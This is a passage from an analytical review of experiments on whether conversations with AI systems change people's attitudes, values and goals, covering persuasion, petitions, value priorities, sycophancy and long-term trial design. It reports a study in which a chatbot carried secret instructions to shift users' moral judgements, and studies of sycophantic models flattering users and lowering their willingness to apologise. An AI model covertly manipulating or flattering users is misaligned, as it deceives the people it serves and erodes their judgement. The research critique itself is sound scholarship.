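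Her attitude has risen by 1.2. Under the earlier decomposition, new beliefs account for 0.5 of this, new weights for 0.6, and the combination of the two for 0.1. Half the change therefore came from the weights, even though none of the model's claims were about what she should care about. Making more claims about one consideration is likely to increase both the belief and weight parts, so we would see a link between the number of claims and agreement whether persuasion worked by changing beliefs or weights.

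Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list three possible reasons why more claims persuade better. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. All three could work through beliefs alone, but in the third case, a participant might come to think that the policy must be a good idea while hardly changing her view of any particular consequence. Questions about those consequences would then miss the change in her beliefs. The example of asylum seekers adds a fourth possibility, that more claims keep one consideration in view for longer. The data don't distinguish between the four.

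Another difficulty is that the researchers randomised instructions, not claims. An instruction to use facts may also make a model's replies longer, more one-sided or more confident, and a confident tone was more persuasive in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. In the contest with human persuaders, persuasion was more closely related to the number of claims than to the number of words, so length alone is a less likely explanation. But the conversations being compared also differed in many other ways.

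The result also doesn't show that giving people facts works better than trying to change their values, because none of the eight strategies was meant to change what participants wanted for its own sake. Moral reframing sounds the most like an appeal to values, but it means arguing that a policy serves values people already have. If it had succeeded, the most natural explanation would have been a changed belief about the policy. Storytelling might make people care more about those affected, but it can also teach them what a policy does. The experiments therefore can't show how well an AI system would do if it tried to change such goals.

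Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. Participants in the largest study had already said how important the issue was to them, because some of the models used the answer for personalisation. Asking again after the conversation would have shown whether it made them care more about the issue, though not how they weighed each consequence. Participants also wrote down why their views had shifted. Researchers could sort these explanations into those about what a policy would do and those about what matters most. Costello and colleagues did something similar, and participants who had become less sure of a conspiracy theory mostly mentioned facts and logic. People aren't always right about why they changed their minds, so this would be supporting evidence at best. A proper answer would need a crossed or information-matched design.

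### Signing a petition

If a person's attitude can change without her goals changing, her actions might seem a better guide to her goals. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both attitudes and actions in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. In two experiments, British adults talked to an AI model about a real petition on a subject such as nuclear weapons, voting reform or the treatment of pigs. They rated their support for the petition on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation, and could then sign it with their real name and email address. The comparison group discussed something non-political.

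The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. But the conversations that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second.

The split between attitudes and signing is clearest for the instruction to give facts about the issue. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a set of randomly chosen instructions, but both produced about the same number of signatures. In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. In both experiments, how much people felt they had learned was closely related to the effect on attitudes (*r*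 = 0.87 and 0.85) but unrelated to the effect on signing.

Presenting facts did change behaviour, but no more than the other strategies did. Even the least effective strategy raised signing by 16.2 percentage points compared with the non-political chat. The most effective, which let the model combine all the others, raised it by 23.7.

The near-zero correlations are also uncertain. With 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval from about −0.47 to 0.55. With eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 has an interval from about −0.60 to 0.79. The strategies' effects on signing spanned only 7.5 percentage points, and with about 1,000 people per strategy, chance alone could spread eight equally effective strategies over roughly 4 points. Such noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The result for the instruction to give facts is better evidence of a split than the correlations, because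 it compares randomly assigned groups.

Attitudes moved mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had, which helps to explain the split. Someone who moves from strong to mild opposition has changed her attitude a great deal but still won't sign. A longtime supporter of voting reform may sign because the model prompted her to, or helped her decide when, without changing her view of the petition. One of the more effective strategies did little more than help people plan when, where and how to act.

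People's goals may have changed even though the facts affected only what they said and not their behaviour, since a person can come to care more about pigs without caring enough to give a campaign group her email address. A strategy can also get more signatures without changing people's goals, because signing is a plan, and depends partly on how much effort it takes and whether a signature seems likely to achieve anything. The supporters who signed were probably acting on goals they already had.

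In an experiment with 2,888 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues told an AI model to explain what individual donations to Save the Children achieve. Participants could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to the model about donating gave 21.3 pence more on average than those who had discussed something else, while professional fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence. Facts about what a donation does may have been more useful here than facts about the issue had been with the petitions. But participants also rated the model higher than the fundraisers for emotional appeal and for pressing them to commit, so the facts may not explain the increase.

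About four and a half months later, the same people got a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much people gave this time. If the first conversation had made people care more about children in need, they should have given more the second time, although the experiment could have missed a small increase. Offering a different children's charity would have tested this better, because what people had learned about Save the Children's work would have mattered much less.

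## What experiments that measured values directly have found

The charity experiment gives only weak evidence of what people cared about months later. Experiments that measure values more directly are rarer and much smaller than the persuasion studies. One found a clear shift in value priorities after a conversation with an AI system, but the shift had disappeared by the next task. Another reports changes in moral judgement that lasted two weeks, but the evidence that they lasted is weak.

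### A thinking partner that took no side

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues had three rounds. In each, participants read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a values questionnaire. One dilemma was the job offer. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old who pays half the household's rent and looks after a younger sibling with a learning disability has signed a tenancy agreement for a place two hours away. All three set someone's own interests against obligations to other people. The researchers varied the order of the dilemmas.

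Participants used AI only in the second round. Before writing their advice, three of the four groups discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The fourth group read the fixed text. The researchers instructed the models to help participants reason, and never to advocate a value, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. They also wrote the opening message participants sent to the models, which asked what was worth weighing, so that no participant could begin by inviting the model to agree with them.

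The three short forms of the questionnaire had 19 portraits each, one for each value, and nobody saw the same portrait twice. In a preliminary study with 100 people, scores on the short forms correlated with scores on the full questionnaire at 0.88 to 0.97. The main outcome was the balance between personal values (openness to change and self-enhancement) and social values (conservation and self-transcendence).

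| AI system | Shift toward personal values, compared with the fixed text | *d* | *p*, corrected for three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 points | 0.51 | 0.004 |
| Claude | 0.38 points | 0.46 | 0.008 |
| Gemini | 0.31 points | 0.37 | 0.020 |

At first, all four groups on average put social values slightly ahead of personal values. After the conversations, the three AI groups put personal values ahead. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement (achievement and power), which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the comparison group.

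These effects call for some caution because they are almost as large as the one that Arieli, Grant and Sagiv got from half an hour of exercises designed to change students' values (*d* = 0.53), even though nobody here was trying to change anyone's values. With 50 people per group, the 95% interval around ChatGPT's 0.43 runs from roughly 0.17 to 0.69. All three systems were also compared with the same group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. If that group happened to score low in the second round, all three effects would be too large.

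Still, changed beliefs about the dilemma are an unlikely explanation. Learning more about a stranger's job prospects gives someone no obvious reason to say that she herself resembles a person who wants to be successful.

### Gone by the next task

In the third round, participants advised on a new dilemma without AI. This took about six minutes, and by the end the differences between the AI groups and the comparison group were close to zero, ranging from −0.06 to +0.08 points. The new dilemma involved the same conflict of values but none of the same facts, so the round was also a simple test of transfer. A changed goal should have lasted six minutes and carried over to a similar decision. The best interpretation is therefore that participants' emphasis changed temporarily, and Rahman and colleagues interpret the results in much the same way.

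However, the AI groups still ended closer to personal values than they began. The published figures for each group's movement imply a net shift of about 0.3 points for the ChatGPT and Claude groups and about 0.2 for the Gemini group. But the comparison group also moved about 0.2 points. Something in the session seems to have pushed everyone in that direction, perhaps reading three such dilemmas in a row or answering questions about values three times.

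The comparison group had read an AI-written text, so the experiment can't rule out a lasting effect common to the text and the conversations. The final result is also imprecise. The largest remaining difference was 0.08, with a 95% interval from about −0.18 to 0.34, so at least half of the original effect could have remained.

The groups did differ in one way at the end: people in the AI groups had become more alike in how strongly they favored some values over others, though not in which values they put first. About half of this difference came from the comparison group, where people's profiles had become more varied. The difference could be a delayed effect of the conversations, but it could equally be related to the fixed text.

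### What the conversation added

The second round took the AI groups between 12.4 and 13.7 minutes and the comparison group 9.1 minutes, a median gap of 3.7 minutes. The AI groups also had to put their own thoughts into words several times before they wrote any advice. This extra thinking and typing might have changed their priorities without any help from an AI system. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the exchange from the effect of the extra time. They found that participants who received more words from the models didn't shift more, but the number of words received doesn't measure how much participants thought for themselves. A better comparison group would read the text and then spend four minutes writing notes in reply to set questions.

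The direction of the shift also needs explaining, because the models weren't instructed to favour personal values. Rahman and colleagues suggest that commercial AI models tend to express the priorities of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that users moved towards those priorities. This is possible, but the experiment didn't test it. The fixed text came from the same three models and had no similar effect, so if the models' values caused the shift, they did so through something that only the conversations contained. That could be new considerations, since the fixed text only restated those already in the dilemma. It could also be the participants' own questions, if people who ask about a job offer mostly ask about the job.

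Researchers could test whether the shift in values depends on what a conversation emphasises by measuring how much of each conversation concerned personal interests. They could also instruct the model to focus on one side, such as family ties, with a random half of participants. If those participants moved toward social values, the shift would depend on emphasis, regardless of the values the model had picked up in training.

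All of the dilemmas belonged to strangers, so it is hard to know what would happen to the woman with the job offer. Her values might shift less because she has thought about her career and her partner for years, or they might shift more because she talks for longer and reveals more. Rahman and colleagues didn't record which option each participant recommended, so there is no evidence that the shift changed anyone's advice, let alone their own decisions.

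The written advice does show that participants used what they had heard, since it shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. But participants who borrowed more did not shift more. Participants' seven ratings of the AI system, including trust, likeability and response quality, together accounted for only 7.5% of the variation in their shifts, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.13). A company that asked users whether they liked and trusted its adviser would therefore learn very little about whether it had changed their priorities.

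### Moral verdicts two weeks later

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried to change people's moral judgments. They recruited 53 people, mostly students, at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight one-sentence cases, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. After rating each of four cases, they discussed it for five minutes with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their rating. After rating each of the other four, they talked to a similar chatbot about a harmless subject, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each case again right after the conversation, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

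The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. The direction was random only when the rating was exactly 5.

| Cases | People | First rating | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control cases | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

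Only 26 of the participants who returned had given a rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for a stricter view. The evidence appears strong because ratings moved in both directions as intended, stayed changed for two weeks and hardly moved in the control cases.

However, the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean moves unusually high or low ratings in the same direction. Suppose that ratings average 5.8, which is roughly right here, and that a person's first rating of a case correlates at 0.6 with their rating two weeks later. Without any persuasion, cases that started at 7.48 would then average 6.81 two weeks later, exactly as observed. Cases that started at 3.19 would rise to 4.23, which accounts for 1.04 of the 1.48 points by which they actually rose. The 0.6 is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one for a single snap judgement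 of a one-sentence case.

The control cases can't rule out regression to the mean as they stand. Their average, which started near the middle, combines cases that people first rated high with cases they first rated low, so any falls and rises largely cancel.

Teng and colleagues address the problem in their supplement by splitting the control cases into those that started above 5 and those that started below it. Neither set changed clearly over the few minutes between the first two ratings, while the cases people had discussed with the persuasive chatbot moved in the intended direction. The difference was clear for the stricter direction (*p* = 0.008) and borderline for leniency (*p* = 0.045). This is a good answer for the immediate effect. The conversations probably changed people's verdicts, although five minutes of thinking about the case may have contributed, because people talked about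 something else in the control rounds.

The supplement gives weaker support to the claim that the effect lasted. Between the second and third ratings, ratings fell in the control cases that had started above 5 (*p* = 0.005), which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean. Ratings showed no clear further change in the cases where the chatbot had argued for leniency. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that persuasion persisted, but the fall in the control cases narrowed the gap between the two groups. To show a lasting effect, they would have to compare the full change from first rating to last with the change in control cases that had started at the same level, and they do not report that comparison. Their overall index of persuasion is not a substitute, because it counts movement toward the middle as success in the persuasion cases but lets upward and downward movements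 cancel out in the control cases.

Choosing the direction of persuasion at random in every case would have avoided most of this problem. Regression to the mean would then have affected both directions equally, and the difference between them would have shown the effect of persuasion.

### Effect sizes that do not add up

The abstract by Teng and colleagues gives effect sizes of up to 2.069 at the two-week follow-up, while the text gives 2.269 for the largest one. Either would be very large, and neither fits the rest of the data. A change of 1.48 points would give a *d* of 2.27 only if the standard deviation were 0.65, but the ratings' reported standard deviations are 0.90 at the start and 2.02 at follow-up.

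The likeliest explanation is that the printed figures are the standard deviations of people's changes, which somebody reported as effect sizes by mistake. Dividing each average change by the printed figure gives a more ordinary effect size, and the *p*-values that follow from it closely match the published ones. This table covers the 26 people who had cases of both kinds:

| Shift | Average change | Printed "*d*" | Change divided by printed figure | *p* that would follow | Published *p* |
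|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter, just after | 1.25 | 1.576 | 0.79 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Stricter, two weeks later | 1.48 | 2.269 | 0.65 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| More lenient, just after | 0.39 | 0.735 | 0.54 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| More lenient, two weeks later | 0.53 | 1.038 | 0.51 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

On this reading, 2.269 is the correct figure and 2.069 is a misprint, but the figure measures how much the changes varied from person to person. The real effects are medium to large. Relative to that variation, they become slightly smaller over the two weeks, whereas Teng and colleagues report that they grew stronger. The average changes did grow a little in points, but not by enough to rule out chance. All of these figures compare people with their own first ratings, so they still include any regression to the mean.

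### A verdict is not a value

Even if the change in verdicts was real and lasted, participants' moral values might not have changed, because the cases give few details and participants have to imagine the rest. For example, if the chatbot persuades a participant that a manager who promoted an underperforming relative was under pressure from his family, she may judge him less harshly while caring about fairness as much as before.

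The chatbot's instructions listed points to raise, most of them about the facts of the case. To make people stricter, it was to stress considerations such as foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and the number of people affected. To make them more lenient, it was to bring up motives, pressure, missing information and whether the damage could be undone. A few of the suggested points, such as proportionality and the duties that come with a role, are closer to moral principles, and a participant who accepted those might judge other cases differently too.

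The study offers one small clue about whether the chatbot changed participants' values. The chatbot had much less influence on how severely participants thought each wrongdoer should be punished. Its overall effect on punishment was modest straight after the conversations (*p* = 0.026) and no longer detectable two weeks later (*p* = 0.62). Someone who had come to care more about fairness would probably want to punish the manager more. Teng and colleagues reply that the chatbot was meant to change only the immorality ratings, and that punishment is a separate judgement. Both points are reasonable, but a chatbot that affects little beyond the one rating it targets is unlikely to have changed someone's values.

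At the follow-up, participants rated the same eight cases again, so they could have remembered the arguments or just their last answers. Eight new cases raising the same moral issues would have been a much better test, especially if half had spelled out motives and consequences.

Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people can like a chatbot even when they notice it is trying to change their minds, so it would have been better to ask participants whether they noticed.

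### Flattery and the wish to apologise

An AI system can also influence people by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then tested the effects of this endorsement in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

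In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from Reddit in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read either a reply that endorsed the poster's behaviour or one that agreed with the readers. Participants didn't know the readers' verdict. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI model. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their own behaviour.

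| Experiment | People | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Participants' own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Style and label made no detectable difference to either outcome. The effects were smaller but still clear when the conflict was real. They compare two kinds of AI reply, and in the imagined conflicts one kind told people they were at fault. Some of the gap may therefore come from critical replies making people more eager to apologise. A comparison group that received no advice would show how much of the gap this explains.

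Sycophancy could have produced these results just by convincing people that they had done nothing wrong, without making them care less about the other person. A woman who has quarrelled with a friend may value the friendship as much as ever, but if she now thinks she behaved well, she has less reason to apologise. For every point by which people felt more in the right, their willingness to repair fell by about two thirds of a point in the two imagined conflicts and about half a point in the live chat. This pattern fits a change of belief but doesn't prove one, because stronger flattery would probably affect both ratings however they are connected.

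"I was in the right" is also hard to classify, because it depends partly on facts, such as how upset the friend was, and partly on standards, such as what friends owe each other. An AI system could raise the rating by persuading her that the friend had overreacted or that she should put her own needs first. Only the second looks like a change in her values, but the rating doesn't distinguish between them.

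Some evidence suggests a change of emphasis. The earlier preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), reports an exploratory analysis in which sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. Users may have given the other person less weight because they hardly came up in the conversation, which would resemble the shift toward personal values after the thinking-partner conversations. But the analysis covered only the models' replies, and the study did not measure how much participants cared about the other person before and after.

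The imagined conflicts would suit a retraction test. After the first ratings, the researchers could tell all participants that most readers had found the person in the wrong, explain why, and ask both questions again. They could also ask participants how much the relationship mattered to them and how they would act in an unrelated conflict.

### Seeing oneself differently

Conversations with AI can also change how people describe themselves. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, asked 92 adults in the United States to rate themselves on 20 personality traits before and after talking to GPT-4o. Half discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and half discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular online. GPT-4o also rated its own traits on the same scale.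 After the personal conversations, people's self-ratings were closer to the model's by an average of about 1.8 percentage points per trait. The impersonal conversations had no clear effect.

The change is small, and Li and colleagues describe the shifts as short-term. Every participant talked to an AI model, so describing their hopes to a person or in a diary might have had the same effect. The finding concerns personality traits rather than goals, but it bears on how researchers measure goals. On Schwartz's questionnaire, people rate how much they resemble someone who wants success, so a conversation that left them feeling more capable could raise their self-enhancement score without making success more important to them. A trade-off task would be less prone to this problem.

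### How the studies compare

None of the four studies stated the consequences of a decision to see whether the effect remained, and none withdrew what the AI system had said. On the other main checks, they differ:

| Check | Rahman and colleagues | Teng and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Value priorities | Verdicts on cases | Feeling in the right, willingness to repair | Self-described traits |
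| Did chance decide who got which advice? | Yes | Not the direction of persuasion | Yes | Yes, for the topic |
| Comparison | Fixed AI-written text | Chat about something else | AI reply that didn't flatter | AI chat on impersonal topics |
| Did they measure beliefs about the case? | No, but the questionnaire doesn't depend on them | No | Only the belief about being right | Not relevant |
| Did they test another decision? | Yes, and the shift didn't carry over | No, the same cases again | No | No |
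| Last measurement | One task later | Two weeks later | Straight after | Straight after |
| Most likely reading | Temporary change of emphasis | Changed verdicts, with doubtful persistence | Changed belief about being right, perhaps also emphasis | Small shift in self-image |

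## Following users over weeks and months

In the experiments on values, each participant had only one session of advice. Many people who rely on an AI system return to it, some of them daily, and the effects of repeated use can't be measured in a single session. A shift caused by one session may fade before the next, or part of it may survive and grow with later conversations. It may also last because the person acts on it. If the woman takes the job while she is thinking mostly about her career, she will soon have ambitious colleagues and a reputation to protect, and a year later her career may actually matter more to her. Teng and colleagues suggest that even subtle effects could add up to large ones, but they tested only one session.

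### How small shifts could add up

Suppose that each week of use shifts a person's priorities by *s*, measured in standard deviations, and that a fraction *r* of the shift she has already built up survives from one week to the next. After *n* weeks, her total shift is

$$S_n = s + rs + r^2s + \dots + r^{n-1}s = \frac{s\,(1-r^n)}{1-r}$$

Over time the shift approaches *s*/(1 − *r*), the level at which she loses as much each week as she gains. With *s* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.9, it settles at 0.5, ten times the weekly effect. With *r* = 0.4, it settles at about 0.08.

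| Share surviving each week | After 1 week | After 4 weeks | After 12 weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| *r* = 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

After one week, the two cases look identical. An experiment would also need about 6,300 people per group to detect an effect of 0.05, compared with about 63 for an effect of 0.5. So finding no effect after one session doesn't rule out a medium-sized shift after a year.

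If a shift disappears by the next task, as it seemed to in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, then *r* over a whole week is close to zero and the shifts don't build up. But someone who consults an AI system before every important decision would still make each one under a temporary shift in emphasis.

The model holds *r* and *s* constant, but probably neither is. Each week of use may add a smaller shift as people hear the same points again, or a larger one as they come to trust the system. Shifts may also fade quickly at first and slowly later. In the largest persuasion study, about 40% of the effect on attitudes remained after a month, which implies an *r* of about 0.8. At that rate only about 1% would remain after five months, yet in the contest between AI models and human persuaders, about 15% of the AI models' effect remained after five to ten months. The two studies differed in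 many ways, so this is only weak evidence that a small part of a shift can last much longer than the model predicts.

Acting on a shift would have a similar effect. Suppose *r* is 0.4, but a tenth of each week's addition never fades because the person has done something that sustains it, such as taking on a new role at work. After a year, the fading part has settled at 0.075 and the lasting part, which grows by 0.005 a week, has reached 0.26. The total is about 0.34 and still rising, compared with 0.08 if the whole addition faded.

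### Estimating the two numbers

A trial can estimate *r* by having some people stop. Imagine that researchers randomly assign people to use an AI system for eight weeks, to use it for four weeks and then stop, or not to use it at all. These are the invented shifts in career importance, relative to the people who never used it:

| Group | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it for eight weeks | 0.17 | 0.28 |
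| Uses it for four weeks, then stops | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Among those who stopped, 65% of the shift (0.11/0.17) remained after four weeks. *r* is the fourth root of 0.65, or about 0.9. Putting that into the formula for week 4 gives an *s* of about 0.05.

The same table can also be used to check the assumption that *s* is constant. At week 8, the two groups differ only by what the second month of use added. That difference is 0.17, the same as the first month's effect, so the weekly effect had not shrunk. A difference of 0.10 would have meant that it had. Measuring again at week 12 would test whether *r* is constant. If it is, the people who stopped should be down to about 0.07 by then. If they were still at 0.11, part of the shift would seem to have become lasting.

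Such estimates are rough even in large trials. With 2,000 people per group and no adjustment for starting scores, the 95% interval around each figure in the table extends about 0.06 either way. The long-run level also depends heavily on *r*. With an *s* of 0.05, it is 0.25 if *r* is 0.8 and 1.0 if *r* is 0.95. Following people for a year is therefore a better way to measure the effect of a year's use than extrapolating from a month.

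### Assigning, encouraging or withdrawing use

Assigning people to use an AI system or to avoid it gives the clearest comparison, but it is hard to keep a group away from AI for months. Most trials let everyone use it and randomise something else. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

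Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute either change to the chatbot, since every participant used one and the cause may have been the holidays or the season. This problem, called background drift, gets worse the longer a study runs.

Researchers can also encourage use without requiring it. They might offer a random half of 10,000 people a free subscription and a weekly reminder to talk their decisions over with the AI system. Suppose 60% of the encouraged group then use it every week, compared with 30% of the others, and the encouraged group's priorities shift by 0.06 more. The offer led an extra 30% of people to use the system weekly, so the estimated effect of weekly use on those people is 0.06/0.30, or 0.2.

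That calculation assumes that the offer discourages nobody from using AI and affects goals only by increasing use. A weekly reminder to think about decisions could break the second assumption by bringing people's careers to mind, so the other group should get the same reminder without the mention of AI. The design also needs about 4,400 people per group to detect the diluted effect of 0.06, compared with about 390 to detect an effect of 0.2. But it is closer to how people use these systems than a fixed daily task is.

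Researchers can't go back and measure the goals people had before years of using AI, but they can ask a random half of these users to stop for a month or two. If the priorities of those who stop change relative to those of the people who continue, continued use was helping to maintain their earlier priorities. If there is no relative change, either the AI system never changed their priorities or the change no longer depends on using it, and researchers can't tell which from this design. The heaviest users may also refuse to take part.

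### When to ask the questions

Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that asking people about their values can change them, so a weekly questionnaire could become part of the treatment. Researchers can check for this by having a random half of each group answer every week and the other half only at the start and end. Over months, people also have more time to change how they use a rating scale, so researchers need to repeat the checks for response shift.

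A study also has to be long enough. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which questioned chatbot users weekly, cites earlier research that recommends at least four weeks for nonlinear patterns to emerge. In the model with *r* = 0.9, the shift is visibly growing after four weeks but has reached only about a third of its final size.

Researchers might be able to ask people fewer questions by inferring their values from their conversations. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants chatted casually with an AI system for a few weeks, then judged its inferred portrait of their values in a two-hour interview. The study examined how people perceived the portrait, not whether their values changed. The method is limited as a measure of change because people who don't use AI leave no conversations to analyse, and what users write depends partly on what the system has just asked them.

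The last measurement should come after a period without AI, because if participants answer straight after their final conversation, a temporary emphasis will look like the result of months of use. Two weeks is a reasonable gap. If *r* is 0.9, 81% of the accumulated shift will remain, while an emphasis that lasts only hours or days will be gone. The gap should be the same for all participants, and the final session should include an unrelated decision with its consequences stated.

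### Dropouts, life events and new models

Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people, and 981 completed the study. They excluded people who missed the daily task three days in a row, sent very few messages or were late with a questionnaire. These rules make sense for studying people who really used the chatbot, but those who didn't finish may have reacted to it differently. If those who finished had shifted by 0.2 on average and the others would not have shifted, the average effect on everyone enrolled would be about 0.08.

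*Living with AI Companions* (2026) had a similar problem with dropout over a longer period. Of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service offering conversations with AI characters, 439 answered a second survey about a year later. The researchers corrected for this with a statistical model of who returns, which helps only if the model is right. They rightly kept the 108 returning participants who had given up chatbots, since excluding them would have limited the main results to people who liked chatbots enough to keep using them. A randomised trial should likewise pay people to answer the final questionnaire whether or not they kept using the AI system, and analyse them in the groups to which they were randomly assigned.

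Comparing people by how much they used the system can mislead, because they chose how much to use it. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after adjustment for how lonely and sociable they were at the start. But someone whose friend had just moved away, for example, might have both talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier for that reason.

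Events such as a friend moving away happen in every group, and with enough people, random assignment spreads them evenly. Researchers should record these events but be careful about adjusting for them, because the advice may have caused some. If AI advice leads more people to change jobs, and new jobs make careers matter more to them, adjusting for job changes would remove part of the effect under study.

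AI companies also update their models. Researchers can keep the model fixed during a trial by using one dated version or running an open model themselves, but after a year few other people may still be using that model. They can instead accept updates and enrol people in batches several weeks apart. An update is a likely cause if priorities shift on the same date in every batch, while a cumulative effect is more likely if they shift after the same number of weeks of use.

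### What the existing trials measured

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group discussed hobbies. About 95% answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later. Of those who had sought personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed it, and the share stayed above 60% even when the advice was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

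These reports may be inflated, since 59.5% of the people who had talked about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Luettgau and colleagues also didn't measure goals. Following advice reflects a person's plans, and the other main outcome, well-being, didn't differ detectably between the groups by the follow-up. Still, the trial suggests that one conversation often leads to action, which is one way a brief shift in goals could become lasting. To test this, researchers could remind a random half of participants to carry out the advice, then check whether their priorities stayed changed for longer than those of the other half.

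Other trials measured what people wanted from AI itself. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) returned to the 981 people who had talked to ChatGPT for 28 days. Participants' preferences for discussing personal issues had shifted from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI model or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. People also rated the AI as more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. This looks more like a new plan than a new goal, because people could have wanted support just as much as before and learned of another way to get it.

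The best evidence on whether effects build up with repeated use comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that acted eager for a relationship. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

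After four weeks, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions scored 5.8 points higher, on a 100-point scale, in wanting future AI companionship than people who had talked to the cold ones. Among people who had only a single conversation, the difference a month later was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A shift that builds up over repeated conversations would produce this pattern. So would one that fades within days, because people in the longer trial had kept talking to the AI until near the end, while the others had gone a month without it. Kirk and colleagues also note that participants weren't randomly assigned between the two trials.

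The outcomes changed differently over the month, so no single *r* would describe them all. People who discussed emotional subjects felt more comfortable sharing personal information than people who discussed politics, and this gap grew from 4.2 points in the first week to 9.3 in the fourth. In the model, that growth implies an *r* of about 0.6. People's sense of the AI as a friend rather than a tool seems to have formed within the first week and then stayed about the same.

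The desire for AI companionship is the closest thing to a goal in these trials. People came to want the relationship-seeking versions even as their appeal faded. Participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. If people wanted companionship only because they expected to enjoy it, that desire should have weakened too. But participants also felt better understood by these versions, so they may have wanted companionship as a means of feeling understood. Asking whether they would still want it if a friend understood them equally well would help to show whether companionship was a goal or a means.

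The effect of repeated AI use is hard to isolate when every participant uses the AI repeatedly. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from an AI model on five consecutive days. Some versions of the model had information about the participant from a survey or earlier conversations, and others had none. Akbulut and colleagues attribute several changes over the five days mainly to repeated exposure, because the changes occurred with or without personalisation. But participants also answered the same questions every day, which might have caused some of the changes.

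| Randomised trial | Use of AI | People who completed it | Outcome closest to a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | One 20-minute conversation | About 95% of 2,302 | Following the advice, which is a plan |
| Fang and colleagues, with the later analysis by Shi and colleagues | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | 981 of 2,539 | Preference for talking to an AI or a person |
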